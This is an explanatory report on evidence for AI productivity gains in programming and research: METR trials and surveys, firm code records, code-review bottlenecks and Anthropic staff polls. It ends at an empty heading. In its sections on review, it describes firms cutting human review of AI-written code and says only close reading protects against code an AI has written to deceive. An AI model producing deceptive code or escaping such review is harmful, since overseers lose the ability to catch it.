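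Based on the transcripts, METR suggests that a trial in which people do one task at a time may understate how much AI can help them. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This is only a correlation, and the extra work may have been worth less.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, later adapted the method to study 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days contained changes that language models estimated would have taken one engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch also treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, and it did not compare the contributors with engineers working without AI.

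METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists that survey, observational work, economic modelling and evaluations of agents, but no new trial with developers.

A fixed-task experiment followed in November. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which all participants tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (giving an existing AI model further training). Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

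This design avoids the main problems of the late-2025 trial. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and both groups had a capable AI, so they had less reason to refuse. Counting only active human time also makes what people do while an agent runs matter less.

But the 1.8 figure compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI. It also comes from a single task with an easily checked score, and agents are unusually good at such tasks. METR had found earlier in the year that agents were much weaker at work that required strategic judgment. Because the pilot varied only the model, it can't show how much human control slows the work.

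## Company experiments and records: more code, longer reviews, few more releases

METR's trials timed a few dozen developers on tasks they had listed in advance, while companies can track all the work of thousands of developers for years. Early company trials, mostly of autocomplete, found clear speedups. Records from 2025 and 2026, after agents arrived, show much larger increases in the amount of code, but small increases or none in finished software. Much of the gain seems to disappear between writing code and releasing it, where people still review, test and decide what to ship.

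### Trials from before agents

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a small web server and randomly gave some of them GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the developer typed. Those with Copilot took 56% less time, a speed factor of about 2.3. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2025) ran a trial inside Google with a more realistic task. In *How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?*, they estimated that AI cut the time for the task by about 21%, a factor of 1.27. For *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026) pooled trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Developers with access to Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, counted as pull requests.

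METR's first trial found a slowdown with much better models, so model quality can't explain the difference, but the choice of task probably explains a lot of it. A small web server is written from scratch, while METR's developers had to fit their changes into large, old projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast inside a single company. When developers there started using AI, they opened 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was only 12%, which could be due to chance.

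Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, but junior and senior engineers gained about equally at the company in the He study. Seniority alone doesn't seem to determine how much AI helps. METR's evidence suggested that familiarity with the particular work mattered instead.

The trials also measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests over a longer period, so a developer with Copilot could choose work that suited the tool or split one change into two. METR's developers had fixed their tasks in advance. The 26% is therefore closer to the gain on tasks chosen with AI available, which is normally higher than the gain on tasks chosen without it.

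### How much more code people produce with agents

Three large studies from 2026 use records instead of randomized trials. Each measures how output changed after people or firms started using AI, then subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. This removes trends that affect everyone, but if people or firms adopted AI for a reason that would have raised output anyway, such as the start of a big project, the result still includes that increase.

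Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied more than 700 firms from 2021 to March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they relied on direct usage data and GitHub activity to determine when each firm began using AI coding agents. They then compared firms that had adopted agents at different times. After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests.

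He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The firm paid for AI coding tools without limits. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

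That ratio includes the effects of everything else that changed at the firm. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to other developers in the same month whose use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who hadn't yet started, give factors of about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither is clearly different from no effect. He and colleagues think these figures are too low, because the methods treat the steep rise in output in early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI, even though nearly everyone was using AI heavily by then. The true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.14 to 1.46, or somewhat higher.

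Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub for *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately. The table gives their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column counts only output that the agent submitted itself, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

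| Change after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents the developer supervises | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

The paper's best-known figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, come from adding up the columns. No group of developers in the data went through all three stages. The autocomplete users started using it in 2022, and the agent users started using agents in 2025. The paper counts agents working alone as adding nothing to releases, because they can't publish one themselves.

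The averages also count every developer equally, however little they code. If one person goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although together they produce only 11% more. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits, while the most active quarter made 62% more. The second figure is a better guide to the effect on people who program for a living.

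People may also take up a new tool just as they begin a burst of work. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its users still made 23% more commits months later. Docker itself may have helped them work faster, so this bias could explain an increase of at most roughly 23%, well short of 109%. For autocomplete, the paper's estimates of 36% more commits and 11% more pull requests fall on either side of the 26% from the randomized trials, which is some reassurance about the method. Demirer and Musolff disclose that they are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

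Chen and Stratton's 23% looks small next to these figures partly because it is an average for whole firms, including staff who hadn't taken up agents. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* describes an earlier analysis with OpenAI in which full adoption of AI coding tools was associated with 113% more pull requests. This is a correlation, and teams that adopt AI fully may differ in other ways.

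### From code to finished software

Although firms wrote nearly a third more code, Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant change in how quickly those firms closed issues (single tasks or bugs) or epics (larger features made up of many issues). The size and complexity of these items hadn't changed either, so each one didn't simply include more work than before. The findings don't rule out a modest increase in speed.

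The GitHub data show a similar pattern, with smaller gains at nearly every step from lines of code to releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human work. Programmers turn lines into files and files into commits, and then someone has to review those commits and prepare a release. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A and the human work at the next stage stays fixed, the output of the next stage grows by:

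G = (θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much a stage depends on the output of the stage below it, and σ measures how easily extra output can replace human work. If σ is close to zero, output and human work are needed in fixed proportions, so more code is useless without more reviewing.

The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Lines of code grew by a factor of 3.28, from which the formula predicts a factor of 1.54 for files. Feeding 1.54 back in gives 1.30 for commits, then 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases, compared with a measured 1.10 for releases. Even with unlimited code, the formula gives an increase in releases of less than 10%.

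The fit is less impressive than it looks because the model has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match. The model also wrongly assumes that people don't move their time to the later stages when code takes less time to write. It predicts about 9% more releases with supervised agents, but the measured increase was 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute such gaps to agents doing some of the later work, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. If that is right, the losses between stages should shrink as agents take on more of the work.

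Lines of code and releases are also weak measures of output. Coding agents tend to write longer code for the same job, so part of the gap between 741% more lines and 109% more commits is probably padding. Release counts can understate the gain, because a project that publishes a new version every month would show no increase even if each version contained twice as many improvements. They would also understate it if projects take longer than 30 weeks to turn new code into a release. The true gain in finished software could therefore be well above 30%.

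### How review becomes the limiting step

A hypothetical team can review ten pull requests a day on average. If requests arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, a standard formula for queues gives the average time from submission to approval as 1/(10 − n) days, where n is the number arriving each day. An increase from eight requests a day to nine, or about 12%, doubles the average wait from half a day to a full day.

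If AI raises the number of requests from eight to 12 a day, the reviewers can still approve only ten, so the backlog grows by two every day. Developers are writing 50% more than before, but the team can merge only 25% more. Faster agents wouldn't help. To merge more, the team has to find more reviewers, spend less time on each request, or let some through unchecked.

The firms Chen and Stratton studied show signs of this pressure. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often and left 35% more comments on each request. The share of employees who review code rose by 14%. With 23% more pull requests, each taking 49% longer to merge, a firm would have roughly 80% more open at any moment.

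But longer waits alone don't explain why firms completed no more features. If every change takes three and a half days longer but still goes through, output is delayed by three and a half days and then continues at the higher rate. The wait reduces output only if the backlog keeps growing, developers abandon more requests, or reviewing takes time they would have spent building features. The higher share of staff reviewing code fits the explanation that reviewing takes time from building, though nobody has shown that the effect is large enough to cancel a 23% increase.

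A company could speed up code review and still have features held up by other steps, such as deciding whether customers want them. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, testing, legal compliance and release procedures as long-standing limits on how fast companies ship. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but that checking, review and security now do.

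### Keeping up by reviewing less

The company with the doubling target instead let more pull requests go without human review. By April 2026 its developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human reviews also became lighter. The share of pull requests on which people left written comments fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout, people approved about half of all requests without comment. The requests they did comment on stayed slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by bypassing its reviewers, who hadn't become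 any faster.

So the 2.09 figure comes from a company that was loosening human control. A rough calculation shows how much that may have mattered. Total requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the share with written human comments fell from 39% to 21%, so the number with comments grew by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 0.21/0.39). If the company had kept the share at 39%, and its reviewers couldn't have written more comments than they did, total requests could also have grown only by a factor of 1.7. Per developer, that is a factor of about 1.1 instead of 2.09. If the company had only kept the old share of requests with any human review, including silent approvals, the same reasoning gives about 1.6 per developer.

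These figures are probably too low, because there is no evidence that the reviewers had reached their limit. Some may have commented less because an AI reviewer had already found the problems. But the calculation does show that requiring a person to click "approve" slows work far less than requiring them to read the code closely enough to comment on it. Only close reading gives much protection against code that a person or an AI has written to deceive.

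People often skip review in public projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappears in figures weighted by contributor, so it may reflect a few prolific people more than a general habit. The review rate fell below 30% among the people who automated most, but they were already skipping review more often than others in early 2024, before agents were in use.

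### Quality, slow adjustment and low-value code

The small increase in finished software may have causes other than review. For example, software quality may have changed in ways the records don't measure. If developers used AI to write better tests or fix old problems, customers would benefit without getting more features or releases. If the extra code was worse, the gains are smaller than they look, and the code will need more maintenance later.

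The evidence on quality is mostly reassuring but limited. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers opened more bug fixes and more new features, by about the same margin, so the extra fixes seem to reflect more work overall rather than more mistakes. These measures cover only days or weeks and don't capture security holes, outages or code that nobody can maintain. In Chen and Stratton's study, reviewers asked for changes far more often, which could mean that the AI's code was worse or that people were checking it more carefully. Jellyfish said of a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's paper that quality didn't seem to be suffering.

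Slow adjustment is a more hopeful explanation that Chen and Stratton take seriously. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that 95% of the firms had adopted agents by the end of the study, but many were still working out how and when to use them. Better code from AI could also reduce the need for human review, though Chen and Stratton's data didn't yet show this. AI wrote only 23% of review comments in March 2026. By then, so few firms lacked agents that the study also had little to compare the newest tools against.

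He and colleagues favour a version of this explanation. Their estimate of the gain rises from a factor of 1.51 three months after a developer starts using AI to 1.99 after nine months. They compare this to the gains from computers in the 1970s to 1990s, which came only once companies had reorganised around them. But AI models also improved during those months. When they tested for the effect of new models, a made-up release date in August 2025 produced as large a jump as the real dates, so their data can't separate the effect of practice from that of better tools.

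Somewhat better evidence from Demirer and colleagues suggests that the gains grow mainly because models improve, rather than because users get more practice. Among people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits declined and then levelled off over the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete had the same model for months, and their gain didn't grow. If practice were the main cause, both groups should have improved steadily. But this evidence is about individual output, so it gives little indication of how long a company needs to rearrange its reviewing and planning.

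The last possibility is that much of the extra software isn't worth much. Demirer and colleagues checked this in app stores, which show what developers publish and roughly how many people use it. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026. But each month's new iPhone apps together collected about as many ratings in their first three months as before, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

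Many of these apps may be Cadillac tasks, made only because AI has made them easy to build. But even twice as many good apps would compete for the same users' limited attention and the same places in the search results, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell the two explanations apart. App stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable even if only one person needs it once. This includes nearly all the code that researchers write to run experiments.

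## What technical workers and researchers report about their own productivity

Code records don't measure how valuable software is to the people who need it. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded.

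The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years, but had used AI for programming for 19 months and coding agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

The survey respondents are not a representative sample. METR recruited them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X and its own contacts, and paid about 70% of them an average of $200. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their networks. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about it more than their colleagues, or have unusual views on it. With so few people responding, even a small tendency of this kind could change the medians a lot.

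### How METR separated value from speed

For the speed question, respondents estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Their answers can be inflated by "Cadillac tasks", which are less important tasks that people take on because AI makes them quick. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to her project.

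For value, METR told respondents to consider what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. It then asked for the gain in three ways, which the Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* reproduces. In paraphrase, they are:

- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- If your team replaced you with people who have your skills and knowledge but no AI, how many would it have to hire?
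- What fraction of your current value could you still produce if you lost access to AI?

The answers "two months", "two people" and "half" each correspond to a factor of 2. All three questions let people imagine which tasks they would choose without AI, so they don't have to count the hours it would take to build the dashboard by hand.

One of the newsletter's two writers, a data columnist, answered the questions himself. He thought a month's work would have taken about an extra week without AI, and that he could produce roughly 80% of the value without it. Both answers give a factor of about 1.25. But he considered only three of the five extra working days critical to the quality of his work. The other two would have gone on additions that readers might not have missed. If those additions were worth nothing, his factor would be about 1.15 (23 working days instead of 20).

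Respondents' answers to the three questions were less consistent with each other than his. METR had expected the "months" and "fraction" answers to match, but found a meaningful gap. It had also expected the number of replacements to be higher than the number of months, since several people lose time coordinating, but it wasn't clearly higher. According to the Financial Times, people gave the lowest estimates when asked for a fraction, at 1.6x on average. Perhaps people are more cautious with a fraction because claiming a fivefold gain means admitting that they could do only a fifth of their job without AI.

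Reported gains were 3x for speed but at most 2x for value. Economic theory predicts a gap in this direction when people spend more time on tasks that AI has made faster. Cunningham and Whitfill think this may partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while national productivity statistics show only modest growth. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger, because it had expected many cases like the academic who now builds small websites. The gap could be narrow because such work is rarer than METR thought, or because some respondents were still thinking about speed when they answered the value questions, which METR says people commonly do. In the second case, the value figures would be too high.

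### Consistent answers and tenfold claims

METR gave each respondent points for suspicious answers and removed the ten, out of 359, who had more than five points. It flagged, for example, people who reported a gain on one measure and a loss on another, and people who claimed more experience with coding agents than with AI programming tools of any kind, which is impossible. The filter was lenient, since someone who answered "two months" and "six people" would have received only one point. About two thirds of respondents were flagged at least once, most often because the shares of working time they reported added up to far more than 100%.

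The answers about value were moderately correlated, so people weren't picking numbers at random. The answers could still be inaccurate, because someone with a mistaken belief can give three consistent answers.

METR also examined the seven people who answered 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could view public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. METR confirmed none of the seven claims of a tenfold gain in value, but these cases provide little evidence about the many people who reported a doubling.

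METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group it examined. They know better than most people that developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated their speed, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this knowledge made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of a large gain. It had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the salaries, and some people offered more than their estimated pay. An employee's offer is also a poor measure of the tools' value when most of the benefit goes to the employer.

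### Surveys of working scientists

Larger surveys cover more fields of science, but they mostly measure how many researchers feel a benefit. The publisher Wiley surveyed more than 2,400 researchers in 2025. In its announcement, quoted in Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025), Wiley reported that 85% said AI had improved their efficiency, and nearly three quarters said it had improved both the quantity and the quality of their work. Only 84% of the sample used AI, so the 85% is almost certainly a share of users, not of everyone surveyed.

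*Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025) describes a similar survey of more than 3,200 academic and corporate researchers, 58% of whom said AI already saved them time. This figure can't be converted into a speed factor, because someone who saves ten minutes a week counts the same as someone who saves two days.

Springer Nature's survey of March 2026 is larger and more recent, with 10,480 researchers in 117 countries or economies. Its press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), reports that nearly half frequently use AI to gather information and edit text, and that fewer use it to review papers.

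These four surveys suggest that many scientists find AI useful, but only METR's estimates the size of the gain. Its results may not apply to scientists who rarely program because, as the Financial Times notes, respondents who spent less time coding reported smaller gains.

### Estimates from people's sessions with AI

Studies based on usage logs don't rely on people's memory, but they still need an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. METR used a language model to make this estimate for Claude Code sessions from seven of its staff, and the resulting estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR told the model to count only successful work and to ignore abandoned tasks, time spent setting up agents, and bugs the agent had introduced.

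METR compared the model's estimates with 34 made by people. The two sets correlated at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, so the model distinguished long tasks from short ones fairly well. But its estimates were usually longer than the human ones. It tended to count a task as successful when the user had simply left, and it could not detect when a later session undid earlier work. Its estimates were also for a generic experienced engineer, while METR's staff often do work they specialise in and would finish sooner.

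Several staff members also estimated, at the end of a day, how many times faster they had completed their Claude Code work than they would have without it. Each person's estimate was lower than the model's estimate for them. So self-reports aren't always the highest estimates, but nobody timed the same work without AI to see which estimate was closer.

To show why its factors are only a soft upper bound, METR imagines a researcher who spends four hours in meetings and four hours coding with Claude Code, doing work that would have taken 16 hours by hand. The factor is 4 for the coding but 2.5 for the whole day, which would have taken 20 hours instead of eight. In METR's check of one staff member's pull requests, about 47% of the estimated time without AI was for work the person wouldn't otherwise have done. If the same were true of this researcher and the extra work were worth nothing, the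 factor for the day would fall to about 1.6. If the model's time estimates were also twice too long, almost no gain would remain. Those assumptions are harsh, since people presumably get something from the extra work, but they show that a factor of 4 in the logs is weak evidence of a large overall gain.

For its study of contributors to OpenAI's Codex, Epoch AI had three language models estimate how many hours of work each pull request represented, and used the middle estimate. It reports that the share of working days with more than 24 hours' worth of output rose from 2% to 8% in a year, but the 2% is just two of 101 days. The more reliable later figures are about 1% at the end of 2025, 5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8% in the second.

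The three models ranked the pull requests almost identically, but for the median pull request, the highest estimate of the work involved was 2.5 times the lowest. If Epoch's estimates were consistently twice as long as they should be, the 8% of days would contain at least 12 hours of work instead of at least 24. With an error like that, the results would still show a rise over time, but the level would be wrong. Epoch also didn't measure how many hours the contributors worked, so we can't calculate a speed factor from its results.

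### The 17% estimate and its logarithm

In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Tamkin and McCrory used a much larger sample of 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai. They had Claude estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%, a speed factor of 5. They then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, to estimate the effect on the whole economy.

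METR summarises the calculation as:

gain ≈ 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

Here 0.11 is the wage-weighted share of work on which people regularly use Claude, and METR gives the result as roughly 17%. The logarithm comes from assuming that when a task gets faster, people do just enough more of it to keep spending 11% of their time on it. Each 1% cut in the task's time then adds about 0.11% to total output, and adding up these gains until the task is five times as fast gives 0.11 × ln 5. If people did the same tasks as before, the gain would be just under 10%. Tamkin and McCrory spread the larger gain over ten years, which gives their published figure of 1.8% a year.

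METR (2026) objects that the factor of 5 applies to the particular requests people bring to Claude, while the 11% covers whole categories of work. Suppose a translator spends ten hours a week on contracts, where AI saves her no time because she has to check every clause. With Claude, she spends nine hours on contracts and one hour on casual emails, which she didn't translate before and which would have taken five hours by hand. Her conversations with Claude show a fivefold speedup, so the calculation treats all ten hours of translation as five times as productive. But she translates 10% fewer contracts and gains only some emails of modest value. METR points out that if enough of this happens, there could be a huge speedup in the conversations and almost no gain in value.

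Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they can't fully account for the time people spend checking and refining Claude's answers. But they also assume no gain on tasks that didn't appear in their sample and no improvement in AI over the ten years, which makes their estimate lower. The 17% is an average for an economy that includes restaurants and construction, so it isn't an estimate for researchers or programmers, who use Claude for far more of their work.

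### Whether self-reports can be corrected

Correcting the 2026 survey for the error found in METR's early-2025 trial gives widely different results depending on the method. Developers in the trial overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points of task time. Someone who reports working three times as fast is claiming that tasks take 33% of the original time, so adding 40 points gives 73%, or a speedup of 1.36x. Expressed as a ratio, the error was an overestimate of speed by a factor of about 1.5, which would reduce 3x to 2x. Subtracting 40 points from the reported gain in speed would reduce it from 200% to 160%, or 2.6x.

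| Reported factor | Add 40 points of task time | Divide by 1.5 | Take 40 points off the speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 9.6 |

The trial can't show which correction is right, because everyone in it used similar tools and the average claimed speedup was only 1.25x. The most literal correction is to add 40 percentage points of task time, but that would cap the result at 2.5x even if AI cut a task's time to zero, which is absurd.

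The trial also measured this error only among experts working on their own code with early-2025 tools. METR's 2026 respondents have many different jobs and use agents that can finish much longer tasks. They also choose their tasks knowing AI is available. Most of METR's questions were about value, which the trial didn't measure. Some respondents had probably heard of the trial and already lowered their answers, in which case subtracting its error would correct those answers twice.

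METR notes that surveys generally find larger gains than experiments. That is some evidence that people still overestimate their gains, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so part of the difference could be real improvement in the tools. The early-2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared beliefs with measurements for the same people and the same quantity. METR's second trial might have provided a newer estimate of the error in people's beliefs, but it couldn't measure the true speedup reliably.

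Survey respondents recalled a median value gain of 1.3x for March 2025. This is close to the speedup the trial's developers believed they were getting at the time, but their measured speed factor was 0.84, meaning AI slowed them down. The respondents may have been right about their own work, which was often less specialised, but their agreement with the developers is no reason to trust the figure, since the developers were wrong.

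Changes in these estimates over time may be more trustworthy than the estimates themselves. With the same wording, the median respondent estimated 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. If people overestimate by the same ratio every year, the error cancels out, and the value of their work with AI rose by about half between March 2025 and March 2026. However, respondents gave all these answers in one sitting, and people who believe that AI is improving quickly may remember it as less useful in the past than it was. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would replace recollections with answers given at the time.

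For now, 1.4x to 2x is better treated as a rough ceiling on the typical gain in value in early 2026 than as a central estimate. The unusual sample, the exaggerated tenfold claims and people's tendency to think about speed rather than value all suggest that the true figure is lower, but not by how much. METR says that averages this high are not implausible, though people might give lower estimates if they thought for longer.

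METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the gain across their company's staff, since they may be less biased than people judging themselves. It also suggests asking respondents what they would accept to give up AI access for a month, then taking access away from some of them at random, so that they have a reason to answer carefully. METR has also collected, but not yet analysed, answers about what respondents allow their agents to do and how they review the results. Those answers could be used to check whether people who keep closer control report smaller gains, though their work may also suit agents less.

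## Anthropic's staff polls and code output: from eight times the code to a researcher's speedup

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much faster they work with Claude. They reported a gain of about 1.5x in 2025 and about 12x in October 2026. Anthropic also published figures in June 2026 showing that, by the second quarter of that year, staff were merging eight times as much code per person as in 2021–2024. In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa used that figure to estimate that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. His estimate doesn't depend on people judging their own speed, but it assumes that the extra code is worth something.

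### The polls from 2025 to October 2026

In a 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. In the questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, they also recalled how much they had used AI 12 months earlier, so the reported growth in use depends on their memory. The first item on the form was the respondent's name, which may have made some people reluctant to criticize their employer's main product.

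Later polls focused on particular models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks published in November 2025, included an internal survey of fewer than 20 people. They were heavy users, who are likely to gain more from AI than their colleagues. Sixteen people answered the survey for Opus 4.6.

The poll for Claude Mythos Preview was much larger. In March 2026, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI model. The median answer was about four times as much output, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

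| Date | Model | Respondents | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude models then in use | Engineers and researchers | 1.5 |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Mean about 2.5 |
| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Median about 4 |
| Mid-2026 | Mythos 5 | Staff in informal polls | About 6 |
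| October 2026 | Unreleased model | Staff in informal polls | About 12 |

The last two rows come from Slack polls that METR saw when it investigated Anthropic's research. The Indian Express reports that users of the best internal model put their gain at about 12x on average, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company. METR estimated that the company's progress was about twice as fast as before. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to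 know by how much.

The respondents changed from poll to poll, and some figures are medians while others are means, so the polls don't provide a reliable growth rate. In METR's experiment with a fixed research task, people with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, and the staff polls imply a ratio of about 2.4 between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 (6 divided by 2.5). The polls may therefore exaggerate the improvement, though METR's figure comes from a single task.

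The March poll was worded better than most. Anthropic asked staff to consider the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, so the poll comes close to measuring the gain on old tasks. This should exclude Cadillac tasks, and if the answers were accurate, the gain in value would be at least 4x under METR's assumptions. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had shown that developers can overestimate their gains.

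Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview called the 4x figure consistent with the company's own experience. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that it wasn't clear what this meant. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without burning out. That is a much stronger claim than saying people finish coding tasks four times as fast.

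### METR's criticism of the 16-person survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also relied mainly on the Opus 4.6 survey to argue that the model could not automate research. The company's own tests no longer helped, because the model scored close to the maximum on most of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence either way.

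The key question was whether Opus 4.6could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding software. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model needed stricter safeguards. It placed the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people initially chose an answer other than the most sceptical one, and Anthropic contacted each of them to clarify. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could still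 bias the result.

Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and expected Anthropic to correct this. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and the months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a field of research.

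These flaws would mostly make the model look less capable, so they don't explain the high productivity figures. Two of METR's other criticisms do apply to those figures. Sixteen people are too few for a precise average, and METR doubts, based on its experience with developers, that staff can judge how AI affects their own work. METR recommended using a larger sample, wording the questions neutrally and letting respondents choose any percentage. The March poll had a larger sample.

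### Eight times as much merged code

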